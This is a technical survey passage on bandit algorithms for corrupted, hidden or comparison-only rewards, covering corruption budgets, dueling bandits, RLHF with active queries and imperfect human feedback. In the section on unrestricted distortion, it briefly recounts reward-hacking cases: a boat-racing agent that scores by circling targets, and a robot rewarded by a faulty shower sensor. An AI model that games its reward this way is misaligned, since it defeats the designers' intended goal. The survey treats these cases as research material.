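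Under randomised response, stronger privacy increases regret. A procedure is ε-locally private if changing a person's true answer multiplies the probability of any report by at most e^ε. For binary answers, the best such procedure has slope (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The coin procedure corresponds to ε of about 1.1. At ε = 0.1 the slope is 0.05, and regret is about 400 times what it would be with honest reports.

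### How a few false reports defeat UCB1

Often the learner doesn't know the form of the distortion but can assume there isn't much of it. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a corruption budget for this case. One of its examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly triggers a competitor's ad without clicking on it, so that the ad looks unpopular.

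In each round, the learner chooses a probability of pulling each arm, and the environment draws a true reward for every arm. An adversary sees these probabilities and rewards and may alter any of the rewards. The learner then draws an arm and sees its possibly altered reward. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the total over all rounds may not exceed C.

Arms A and B again have true means of 0.7 and 0.4, and the horizon is 10,000 rounds. UCB1 is deterministic, so the adversary can predict when it will pull A and replace A's reward with 0 each time. After 94 such pulls, A's score is 0.4427. If B's average stays at 0.40, its score never falls below 0.4431, so UCB1 doesn't pull A again. The adversary has removed about 66 units of reward from the reports, and the learner's regret is about 2,970, almost as much as if it had always pulled B.

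About two thirds of these false reports come in the first 900 rounds. The number the adversary needs grows only with log T, so in a million rounds it would need 169. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) simulated a related attack that made a UCB learner pull an inferior arm 9,999,998 times, compared with 156 times without the attack.

Accurate reports would eventually outweigh the false ones, but the learner has to keep pulling A to get them. UCB1 stops pulling A because its confidence radius allows only for noise. If the learner knows C, it can add C/n to the radius of an arm with n pulls, since tampering can shift the average of n reports by at most that much. In the example, C/n is 66/94, or 0.70, which is the amount by which the attack lowered A's average.

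Lykouris and colleagues study a learner that uses these wider intervals, pulls all surviving arms in turn, and drops an arm once its interval lies entirely below another's. They prove that its regret is at most of order Σ (log T + C)/Δ. Wider intervals take longer to separate, so the learner has higher regret than it would with standard intervals when nobody tampers with the reports.

### From multiplicative to additive dependence on C

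To avoid that problem, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the algorithm, a slow one in a random fraction 1/C of the rounds and a fast one in the rest. On average, the slow copy then receives at most about one unit of corruption, so its intervals need hardly any widening. Whenever it drops an arm, the fast copy must drop that arm too. This works because the adversary has to commit to its changes before the learner draws a copy. If C is unknown, the learner runs about log T copies, each half as likely to be used as the one before, so that one of them is slow enough for the actual C.

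The slow copy needs on the order of log T / Δ² pulls to drop a bad arm. It acts in only one round in C, so this takes C times as many rounds, during which a misled fast copy may keep pulling the bad arm. The regret bound therefore grows by a factor of C, to order K·C·Σ 1/Δ up to logarithms. Lykouris and colleagues measure regret on the corrupted rewards, as if the learner received them, but note that the same guarantee holds for true rewards.

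*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a regret bound in which the corruption term is added rather than multiplied. Its algorithm, BARBAR, never permanently drops an arm and runs in epochs, each about four times as long as the last.

1. Estimate each arm's gap from the reports of the previous epoch only.
2. Give each arm a number of pulls proportional to 1 divided by the square of its estimated gap, up to a cap that grows with the epochs.
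3. Make these pulls in random order.

Suppose an arm gets n of the N rounds in an epoch. The adversary doesn't know which ones, so only a fraction n/N of its tampering affects the arm. If the tampering totals C_m in the epoch, it shifts the average of the arm's n reports by about C_m/N. Shifting the average by 0.3 therefore takes total tampering of about 0.3N, even if the learner rarely pulls the arm. Because BARBAR discards old reports, the false estimate does most of its harm in the next epoch, so the harm is proportional to the corruption that caused it.

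BARBAR doesn't need to know C, and its regret on true rewards is, up to logarithms, of order

KC + Σ 1/Δ.

With ten arms, a million rounds and gaps of about 0.003, the regret without corruption is of order √(KT), or about 3,200. If C is 100, the additive bound adds 1,000 to this, while the multiplicative bound is about 3 million, more than the total reward available.

When regret is measured in true rewards, it must grow at least linearly with C in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms, one that always pays 0 and one that always pays 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the reported rewards with probability 1/2, which uses C units of corruption on average. The learner cannot tell from these reports which arm is better, so it loses an amount of order C, even if it knows C.

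The factor K in BARBAR's bound comes from an attack that makes all the arms look equally good in one epoch. BARBAR responds by pulling every arm equally often in the next epoch, which can make that epoch K times longer and add about (K − 1)C to the regret. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) introduces a variant, BARBAT, that fixes the epoch lengths in advance and gives any spare rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. The adversary therefore cannot lengthen an epoch, and the same attack adds only a constant multiple of C to the regret.

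### Regret on true or corrupted rewards

Some bounds appear to beat the linear lower limit. According to Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, the algorithm from *Tsallis-INF* (2018) has regret of order

K log T / Δ + √(C·K log T / Δ),

where Δ is the smallest gap. Ito proves a lower bound that matches this up to logarithms, and Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, reduce the logarithmic factors in the upper bound.

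The square root arises because this regret counts corrupted rewards. In the example with swapped arms, a learner that pulls the truly worse arm in a swapped round receives a corrupted reward of 1, which offsets its losses in the other rounds. Ito shows that regret on corrupted rewards and regret on true rewards can differ by up to 2C. With two arms, a gap of 0.3, 10,000 rounds and C = 1,000, the formula gives about 310 on corrupted rewards. Adding 2C gives a weaker guarantee of about 2,310 on true rewards.

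The right measure depends on what the adversary changes. If bad weather makes a restaurant's terrace unpleasant for a week, customers have a worse time, so the learner should be judged on the corrupted rewards. If a competitor posts fake reviews, the meals are as good as before, and the learner should be judged on the true rewards. Hidden-reward problems are usually of the second kind.

### Linear bandits

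In a linear contextual bandit, each arm has d features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The learner estimates the weights from all the reports together, so one false report can distort its reward estimates for many arms. Early robust methods widened the confidence region by an amount proportional to C. The extra width added to the regret bound in every round, which produced a multiplicative term of order dC√T.

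He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give less weight to the reports that could do the most damage. A report about an unusual arm has a large influence because few other reports constrain the estimate in that direction. If u is the learner's uncertainty about the chosen arm, their algorithm CW-OFUL gives the report a weight of

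min(1, α/u).

With these weights, tampering that totals C can shift the estimate by at most αC, relative to its uncertainty. Noise causes an error of order √d on the same scale, so setting α to about √d/C makes the effect of corruption no larger than that of noise. Regret on true rewards is then of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bounds. With d = 10, T = 10,000 rounds and C = 50, the two terms are 1,000 and 500, while the earlier dC√T is 50,000.

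The adversary here is stronger than the one BARBAR faces, because it sees which arm the learner has pulled before it alters the reward. Choosing arms at random therefore no longer limits the corruption's effect, and not knowing C can greatly increase regret. If the learner tunes CW-OFUL for a corruption level of √T, its regret stays of order d√T as long as C is below √T, but may be linear in T above that. Every algorithm with near-optimal regret in the absence of corruption has this weakness, as He and colleagues prove. An algorithm with a higher regret rate, such as T^(3/4), might tolerate more corruption. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, had found the same pattern for a fixed set of arms, with an added regret term that is linear in C if the learner knows C and quadratic if it doesn't. The quadratic term also reaches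 order T when C reaches √T.

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) still describes the rate of He and colleagues as optimal and extends the problem to noise with occasional extreme values. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) reaches the same rate when an adversary also chooses the true rewards. Algorithms for adversarial rewards usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the pull that produced it, so an adversary can magnify the effect of each unit of corruption by tampering only with improbable pulls. The paper's algorithm uses an estimator that avoids this division.

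The table compares the main bounds, without logarithmic factors. For *Tsallis-INF*, Δ is the smallest gap.

| Method | Setting | Is C known? | When the adversary acts | Regret bound | Rewards counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | K arms | No | Before the draw | K·C·Σ 1/Δ | Corrupted, extends to true |
| Gupta and colleagues | K arms | No | Before the draw | KC + Σ 1/Δ | True |
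| *Tsallis-INF* | K arms | No | Before the draw | K/Δ + √(CK/Δ) | Corrupted |
| He and colleagues | Linear, random noise | Yes | After the pull | d√T + dC | True |
| *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* | Linear, adversarial rewards | Yes | After the pull | d√T + dC | True |

### Unrestricted distortion

A budget helps only if the total distortion is small compared with T. A constant bias of 0.2 in one arm's reports requires a budget of 0.2T, which makes every bound in the table for true rewards linear in T. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of large, permanent distortion. In a boat-racing game, a trained program learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, although it lost every race. The paper also describes an imaginary household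 robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward whenever the robot stands there.

In one model of corrupted rewards, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ between states, turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. If the agent can go to any state and stay there, the problem is a bandit with one arm per state. Regret is calculated from the true rewards.

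Their no-free-lunch theorem states that if an agent can't rule out any true rewards or any corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof is easiest to follow with two options. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0 for baking cakes. In one possible world, these reports are correct. In another, the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 1 for cakes, and the sensor inverts both. The robot observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way.

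As with the two arms that no signal could separate, each choice is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. Over t rounds, the regrets in the two worlds add up to t, so at least one of them must be t/2 or more. The worst policy has a regret of t, so no policy can improve on it by more than a factor of two. Tossing a coin in every round achieves this, with a regret of t/2 in each world.

The general proof pairs every world with a mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the reports the same. Any policy's total true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. The proof then takes the world where the best policy's total, M, and the worst policy's total, m, differ most. The best total in its mirror image is t − m, so any policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m. At least one of these regrets is therefore at least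 half of M − m, the largest regret that any policy can have.

Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, since it allows reports unrelated to the truth. But limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to fix the problem. Suppose ten options have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent knows that at most two reports are false. A Bayesian agent that tries to maximize true reward will usually settle on one option, say the one reported as 1.0. But its true reward could be 0.1, and the option reported as 0.1 could be worth 1.0. The agent would then lose 0.9 per round forever, and further visits would only repeat the same reports.

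### Reports about a state from elsewhere

In this model, as in an ordinary bandit, the agent gets reports about an option only by choosing it, so nothing contradicts a false report. The first remedy Everitt and colleagues study is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can receive reports about one state while in another.

Suppose the robot hears the values of both the bathroom and the kitchen in each room, and knows that at most one room distorts these reports. In both rooms, it hears that the bathroom is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. These values must be correct, because otherwise both rooms would be distorting reports. With ordinary feedback, the robot would hear the bathroom's value only in the bathroom and the kitchen's only in the kitchen. The true values of the bathroom and kitchen could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

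If the two rooms gave conflicting reports, the robot couldn't tell which to believe, but a third room would settle the matter. In general, if up to q states may distort reports, the agent can learn every true reward if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can get reports about it from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where its designers check it.
- The agent can get reports about it from more than 2q states, so that the majority must be right.

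The agent then learns all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret goes to zero. Careful human evaluations, a form of audit, can meet the first condition. Stories about what people value may meet the second, because an agent can hear them in many places. Watching a person act is less reliable, since actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

The crucial assumption is that distortion depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. The hidden utility bandit has a similar structure, because the learner can ask about an item without pulling an arm that produces it. This would protect the learner from a fault tied to one arm, but not from a professor who misjudges theory papers, because the professor gives the same wrong answer whichever conference's papers the student last read.

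### Randomising among good options

If no such reports are available, the agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among options that look good. Everitt and colleagues call this quantilisation, following earlier work by Taylor. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

A higher threshold δ selects better options, but fewer of them, so the corrupt ones can make up a larger share. If at most q of n states are corrupt, the best threshold for the guarantee is 1 − √(q/n), and the average regret per round is then at most

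1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. In the ten-option example, the threshold is 0.55, so the agent picks one of the five options with reports from 0.6 to 1.0. In the bad case, where the option with a report of 1.0 is really worth 0.1, the five are worth 0.62 on average. The agent loses an expected 0.38 per round instead of 0.9. But when all the reports are correct, it earns 0.8 on average instead of 1.0.

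The guarantee needs three assumptions. The agent must know a limit on the number of corrupt states, though not on the size of the errors. It must be able to reach any state and stay there, which is always possible in a bandit. Finally, states with high true rewards must be common. Everitt and colleagues assume that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have true rewards below δ, so at least half must have true rewards of 0.5 or more. With only two states, one possibly corrupt, the bound is 0.91 and offers almost no protection.

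The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that sometimes picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent picks between the two states at random, so it avoids the corrupt one half the time. Unlike decoupled feedback, quantilisation never reveals which reports are false, so its regret can keep growing linearly.

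## Learning from comparisons alone

In the hidden utility bandit, the learner has to spend a round asking for a comparison, whereas every round of a dueling bandit is a comparison. The learner pulls two arms, receives both rewards without seeing them, and finds out only which arm won. Yue and Joachims introduced the model in 2009 for search engines, which can merge the results of two ranking methods into one page and infer from a user's clicks which method that user prefers.

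### The model and its regret

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, assume that each arm has a mean utility μ between 0 and 1. A link function converts the difference between two utilities into a probability of winning. With their linear link, arm a beats arm b with probability

(1 + μ(a) − μ(b)) / 2,

so an arm with utility 0.7 beats one with utility 0.4 in 65% of duels. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 is another common choice, known as the logistic link.

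If the learner pulls arms a_t and b_t in round t, its regret is

R(T) = Σ [μ* − (μ(a_t) + μ(b_t))/2].

A round adds regret unless the learner compares the best arm with itself. The result of that comparison is a fair coin toss and gives no information, so the learner has to pull a worse arm to learn anything. Some papers calculate regret from only the better of the two arms, which lowers the measured regret of learning.

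In a 2012 version of the problem, Yue and colleagues drop the utilities and work directly with a table of winning probabilities. The best arm is then usually defined as the Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. An arm's gap is the Condorcet winner's chance of beating it, minus 1/2, and the regret in each round is the average gap of the two arms compared. With the linear link, this regret is half the regret in utilities.

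### Relative upper confidence bounds

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) adapts UCB1 to such a table. Its algorithm, RUCB, repeats four steps.

1. For each pair of arms, calculate an upper bound on the probability that the first beats the second. The bound is the first arm's share of wins so far plus √(α ln t / n), where n is the number of duels between them, t is the round and α is a constant above 1/2. An arm's bound against itself is exactly 1/2.
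2. Pick a champion at random from the arms whose upper bounds against all the others are at least 1/2. If there are none, pick any arm.
3. Choose as its opponent the arm with the highest upper bound on beating the champion. The champion itself is a candidate.
4. Pull both arms and record the winner.

Suppose α is 1 and the learner has played 300 rounds with three arms. A has won 90 of 150 duels against B and 70 of 100 against C, and B has won 30 of 50 against C. The upper bound on B beating A is 0.40 + 0.195 = 0.595, and the upper bound on C beating A is 0.30 + 0.239 = 0.539. All three arms can still be champion. If RUCB picks A, it chooses B as the opponent, because 0.595 exceeds both 0.539 and A's 0.5 against itself.

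If the shares of wins stay the same, C's bound against A falls below 1/2 after 25 ln t duels, or about 230 at round 10,000. B is closer to A and needs 100 ln t duels, or about 920. Once both bounds are below 1/2, neither B nor C can be champion or face A, so RUCB pulls A twice. Because ln t keeps rising, RUCB occasionally tests the other arms again.

An arm with gap Δ therefore takes part in about ln t / Δ² duels with the winner. Each duel adds Δ/2 to the regret, for a total of order log T / Δ, as in the standard bandit. Yue and colleagues proved that regret must grow as K log T / Δ on some instances, where Δ is the smallest gap. The guarantee for RUCB limits the duels between each pair of arms separately, so it sums about K²/2 terms. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) later achieved regret of order K log T without restrictive assumptions about the table.

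### Why the √T rate survives

Ailon and colleagues show that an ordinary bandit algorithm can solve the utility-based problem. Their method, Doubler, divides the rounds into epochs of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. In each round, it draws the left arm at random from the arms it pulled on the right in the previous epoch. A bandit algorithm such as UCB1, restarted at the start of each epoch, picks the right arm and receives a reward of 1 if that arm wins and 0 if it loses.

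The left arm's average utility m does not change within an epoch. With the linear link, a right arm y wins with probability 1/2 + (μ(y) − m)/2, so the bandit algorithm is solving an ordinary bandit problem in which every gap is half its true size. Its usual guarantee limits the regret from the right arm. The left arm repeats the right arm's choices from the previous epoch for twice as many rounds, so its regret is twice the right arm's regret in that epoch. If the bandit algorithm's regret grows as √T, the last few epochs account for most of the total and Doubler's regret also grows as √T. If the bandit algorithm's regret grows as log T, all the epochs contribute about equally, and Doubler adds another factor of log T.

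Another of their methods, MultiSBM, removes that extra factor. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), MultiSBM uses the previous round's right arm as the new left arm and keeps a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each possible left arm. A third method, Sparring, runs two bandit algorithms against each other, with each choosing one arm. Sparring did best in Ailon and colleagues' experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

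The √(KT) rate cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. A learner that sees rewards can simulate a duel by pulling both arms and tossing a coin weighted by the two rewards. Any dueling algorithm with a better rate would therefore give a better algorithm for the standard bandit, where √(KT) is the best possible rate.

Hidden rewards thus increase regret much less here than in the active bandit, where the rate rises to T^(2/3), because each observation adds less regret. Suppose two arms have utilities of 0.7 and 0.69. With the linear link, the learner needs about 10,000 duels for the better arm's expected lead to equal one standard error. Each duel adds half the gap, or 0.005, to the regret, for a total of about 50. If the learner instead had to ask a teacher in rounds that earn nothing, and each answer were as informative as a duel, it would lose 0.7 per question, or 7,000 in all.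 With a gap of 0.1, the total loss would be 5 with duels and 70 with questions.

Unlike asking a question, dueling the best arm against another arm incurs less regret as the gap between them shrinks. In partial monitoring terms, the game is locally observable because two arms that tie for best can be compared by pulling only those two.

### When preferences go round in circles

A utility-based model rules out cycles, because if A has a higher utility than B, and B than C, then A must beat C. Real preferences can form a cycle when users care about different things, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C and C usually beating A. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that the search-ranking data it used, MSLR-WEB10k, has no Condorcet winner. Researchers have proposed several other definitions of the best arm.

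| Winner | Definition | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other arm more than half the time | No |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other arms | Yes |
| Borda | Has the highest average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent | Yes |
| Von Neumann | A random mixture of arms that wins at least half the time against any arm | Yes |

The definitions can give different winners even when there is no cycle. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* gives an example in which arm c beats every other arm 51% of the time, while arm b wins 49% of its duels with c and all of its duels with the other arms. With ten arms, b wins 94% of duels against random opponents and c only 51%. So c is the Condorcet winner, but b is the Borda winner, and many people would consider b the better choice. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner for search engines, arguing that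 users who had to choose between the two would pick it.

The choice of definition also affects the regret rate. The learner can find the Borda winner with an ordinary bandit algorithm by giving each chosen arm a random opponent. But if two leading arms have nearly equal Borda scores, a duel between them does not show which score is higher, because the scores depend on how each arm fares against all the others. The learner has to pull weak arms as opponents, and each such duel adds about the same regret however close the leaders are, as each observation does in the active bandit.

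*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) shows that if an adversary can change the winning probabilities from round to round, minimax regret against the Borda winner grows as T^(2/3). Regret grows more slowly, as √(KT), in an earlier adversarial model based on utilities. If a fixed gap Δ separates the best Borda score from the rest, regret is of order K/Δ² up to logarithmic factors, instead of K/Δ.

*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) extends the adversarial problem to episodes of H steps, in which the two arms the learner pulls can affect which of S states comes next. If the learner knows how the arms affect the next state, the minimax regret over T episodes is of order (H³SK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for large T, up to logarithms. The regret would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3) if the arms had no effect on the next state, so this effect doubles the regret when episodes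 have eight steps.

### Lopsided comparisons

With a logistic link, comparisons between arms with very different utilities are nearly useless for measuring those utilities, for the same reason that a highly rational teacher reveals little about a large gap. Let M be the largest value of 1/(P(1 − P)) over all pairs of arms, where P is the probability that the first arm beats the second. M measures how severe the problem can get, and it is about 22,000 if utilities range from −5 to 5.

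Earlier methods for linear utilities with d features had regret bounds of order M·d√T. The factor M should rarely matter for a learner that does well, because such a learner mostly pulls good arms, and duels between good arms are close. In a close duel, P is near 1/2, so 1/(P(1 − P)) is only about 4.

Two papers from September 2026 use this observation to prove regret bounds, and both also cover nonlinear utilities. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, present GINOP, an algorithm that keeps a set of utility functions that fit the answers so far. In each round it pulls the pair of arms with the highest sum of estimated utilities plus a bonus for the pair. The bonus is the largest disagreement within the set about the difference between the two arms' utilities. It is zero if the arms are the same, so the learner pulls two different arms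 until it is fairly sure which is best.

For linear utilities, GINOP has regret of order

d√T + M·d³,

up to logarithms. The first term matches a known lower bound, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct rewards. This is true only over very long horizons. With d = 10 and M = 22,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is 22 million. It is larger than the first until about 5 trillion rounds, although the total is already below the older bound after 10,000. In simulations with 30 arms and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than the earlier methods. At that horizon the simulations are better evidence of its practical value than the bound is.

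The other paper, *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers contextual dueling bandits. Its algorithm, SI-CDB, first picks the arm with the highest estimated utility, then a second arm that could plausibly be better, given the answers so far. If utilities are linear and lie between −B and B, regret is of order d√(BT) + d²B²M², up to logarithmic factors. With B = 5 and d = 10, the second term is about 10¹², far larger than the corresponding term for GINOP.

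Zhang and colleagues also explain why a learner should choose two good arms even if only the first one counts. If the first arm is excellent and the second is poor, the result of the duel is almost certain in advance, so the learner gains little information from it. A duel between two good arms is closer and therefore more informative.

### Asking only when uncertain

In these models the learner gets an answer in every round, but each answer from a human annotator takes time or money. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study a contextual dueling bandit in which the learner decides whether to ask for a comparison. The context might be a user's request to a language model, with possible replies as the arms. Utilities are linear in d features, and the algorithm, APPO, works as follows in each round.

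1. Estimate the feature weights from the answers received so far.
2. Draw the second arm at random. As the first arm, choose the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over the second.
3. Calculate how uncertain the difference between the two arms is, given the pairs compared so far. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, pull both arms without asking.
4. Otherwise, redraw the first arm from a policy that favours arms with high estimates in the past. Ask which of the two arms is better, then update the weights and the policy.

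The threshold is about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest nonzero gap in any context. The error in an estimated difference is about √d times the uncertainty, so the error is less than Δ when the uncertainty is below the threshold. Any arm other than the best is at least Δ worse, so the learner chooses the best arm whenever it doesn't ask.

Each question reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so the learner asks only roughly d²/Δ² questions, where Δ is the threshold. The regret comes from the rounds with questions. Over n such rounds it is of order d√n, so the total is of order d²/Δ. Neither the number of questions nor the regret grows with the horizon. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the learner asks about 10,000 questions and has regret of about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

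These bounds are less favourable than they look. Ji and colleagues count only the first arm's regret, arguing that users will choose the better reply. But the second arm is random and may lose a fixed amount in every round. A learner could omit the second arm in rounds when it doesn't ask for a comparison, but counting that arm's regret in the other rounds could raise total regret to order d²/Δ², the same dependence on the gap as in the active bandit. The algorithm also requires Δ as an input, and with many contexts the smallest gap may be close to zero. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values of Δ.

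They also tested a practical version, ADPO, on a language model with 7 billion parameters. ADPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the model is confident about which reply people would prefer, ADPO uses the model's own prediction as the label. Otherwise, a person labels the comparison. ADPO used about half as many human labels as DPO, and the resulting model scored 0.35% higher on a set of standard benchmarks. The regret theorem does not cover ADPO.

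### Flipped answers

So far the only errors in the answers have come from noise. An adversary might instead reverse some of them, for example by using fraudulent clicks to make the wrong search result win. The corruption budget C is then the number of reversed answers.

As with numerical reports, regret must grow at least in proportion to C. Suppose that either A beats B in 60% of duels or B beats A in 60%. An adversary who reverses one in six of the better arm's wins makes every duel a fair coin toss in both cases. This takes one reversal per ten duels on average, so C reversals hide the better arm for about 10C duels. Whichever arms the learner pulls during those duels, its regret averages 0.05 per round over the two cases, for a total of C/2. A smaller gap would reduce the regret per round, but the adversary could hide the better arm for proportionally longer, so the total would still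 be C/2.

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil studied this problem for K arms in 2021, and Di, He and Gu studied it with contexts and linear utilities in 2024. The 2024 algorithm adapts the weighting in CW-OFUL, the robust algorithm for linear bandits, to comparisons. It estimates the feature weights by maximum likelihood, but gives less influence to an answer if the learner is very uncertain about the pair being compared. The part of the regret due to corruption again grows in proportion to dC.

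### Human error that shrinks over time

People who give poor answers at first may improve as they learn what they like. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, ask whether this makes the learner's task easier than it would be with arbitrary corruption. In their model, a person misjudges the difference in utility between two arms, and the link function then turns the misjudged difference into a probability. In round t, the error can be at most a constant times

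t^(ρ−1),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Within that limit, the error can take any value and can depend on the arms and the true utilities.

The parameter ρ measures how slowly the errors shrink, and if ρ is 1, they need not shrink. The table shows the limits for a constant of 1 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds.

| ρ | Largest error in round 100 | Largest error in round 10,000 | Largest total error | Larger of √T and T^ρ |
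|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1,330 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Cheng and colleagues state that any learner's worst-case regret is at least of order

d·max{√T, T^ρ},

even if it knows ρ. Arms here are points in a d-dimensional space rather than items on a list. The rate is the same as for arbitrary corruption with a budget of T^ρ, so the gradual improvement appears not to help.

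A one-dimensional case adapted from their proof, with ρ = 0.75 and T = 10,000, shows why. Each arm is a number a between −0.224 and 0.224, with utility θa − a²/2, where θ is either 0.224 or −0.224. The best arm is a = θ, so the learner must find the sign of θ.

When the learner pulls arms a and b, the true difference in utility is θ(a − b) − (a² − b²)/2. Suppose the person's error exactly cancels the first term. The error needed is never more than 0.1, which the model allows even in the final round. The answers then depend only on which arm is closer to zero, so they are the same for both signs of θ.

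The learner's safest choice is a = 0, which loses θ²/2, or 0.025, per round. Any other arm loses more on average over the two signs. Total regret is therefore at least 250, or T^ρ/4 in general. Over 100 million rounds, with θ reduced to match the smaller errors, it would be 250,000, while √T is 10,000. Knowing ρ doesn't help the learner, because ρ limits the size of the errors but not their direction.

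The factor d in the lower bound is less secure. In d dimensions, the published proof cancels the effect of each coordinate of θ separately and counts only the error needed for the largest one. To hide all the signs at once, the person's error would have to cancel the sum of these effects, which can be up to d times as large. The argument supports growth of order T^ρ, but not the factor of d. Cheng and colleagues extend the result to linear utilities. Its growth with T matches that of an algorithm Yao and colleagues had published in 2022 without a lower bound.

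For the upper bound, they assume that utility is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere around a single peak. Their algorithm, RoSMID, climbs towards the peak by small experiments. In each round it compares its current arm with a nearby one in a random direction, uses the answer to estimate which way is uphill, and takes a step that way. The size of the step is proportional to

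√(log T) / (d·T^max{0.5, ρ}).

A larger ρ makes the steps smaller, so a run of misleading answers does less damage. Regret is at most of order d·max{√T, T^ρ}, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound's growth in T.

Setting RoSMID's step size requires knowing ρ. When ρ is unknown, a step size that tolerates more error can also increase regret when the person makes no systematic errors. If the step size shrinks as T^(−α), with α between 1/2 and 1, regret stays sublinear as long as ρ is less than (1 + α)/2. But on some instances regret is at least of order T^α even without systematic errors. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the total error the learner can tolerate from about T^0.75 to about T^0.9, but for 10,000 rounds it also raises T^α from 100 to about 1,600.

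Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users with five-dimensional arms, 100,000 rounds and a logistic link. For values of ρ from 0.5 to just under 1, regret grew more slowly than T^ρ. This agrees with the upper bound, but the simulated errors may have been milder than the worst case. In a second test, with ρ unknown to the algorithms, RoSMID did best and Sparring came close despite having no proven guarantee. Doubler did worst, probably because its guarantee requires a linear link. Each result is an average of only five runs. None of the tests used answers from real people, so we can't tell from them what value of ρ would describe a human annotator.

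## Several sources of unequal quality

In the models of corruption and human error described so far, all reports come from the same source. The hidden utility bandit has several teachers, but the learner knows how accurate each one is. An organisation with dozens of annotators, sensors or test laboratories often doesn't know which of them to trust.

A learner can find the least noisy source by asking each one about the same arm many times and measuring how widely its answers scatter, even if it doesn't know the right answer. Repeated questions don't reveal bias, because a source that always overstates an arm by 0.2 adds the same error to every answer. To cope with biased sources, the learner therefore needs outside information, such as a limit on how large the bias can be.

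### Choosing among noisy sources

In Anand and colleagues' model, the sources are unbiased and differ only in their standard deviations σ_j. In each round the learner picks one of K arms and one of M sources, without knowing the arms' means or the sources' standard deviations. All sources cost the same, and regret depends only on the arms, so a noisy source increases regret only by making the learner take longer to tell the arms apart.

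With Gaussian noise of variance σ², a well-tuned bandit algorithm has regret of about 2σ²·ln T/Δ for each inferior arm. Suppose four of five arms are worse than the best by Δ = 0.1, and the algorithm runs for T = 1,000,000 rounds. Total regret is about 11 with a source whose σ is 0.1, and about 1,100 with a source whose σ is 1.

Suppose one source has σ = 0.1 and nine have σ = 1. A learner that picks sources at random faces their average variance, which is (0.01 + 9)/10 = 0.901, or about 90 times the variance of the best source. Its regret is about 1,000, compared with about 11 when using only the best source.

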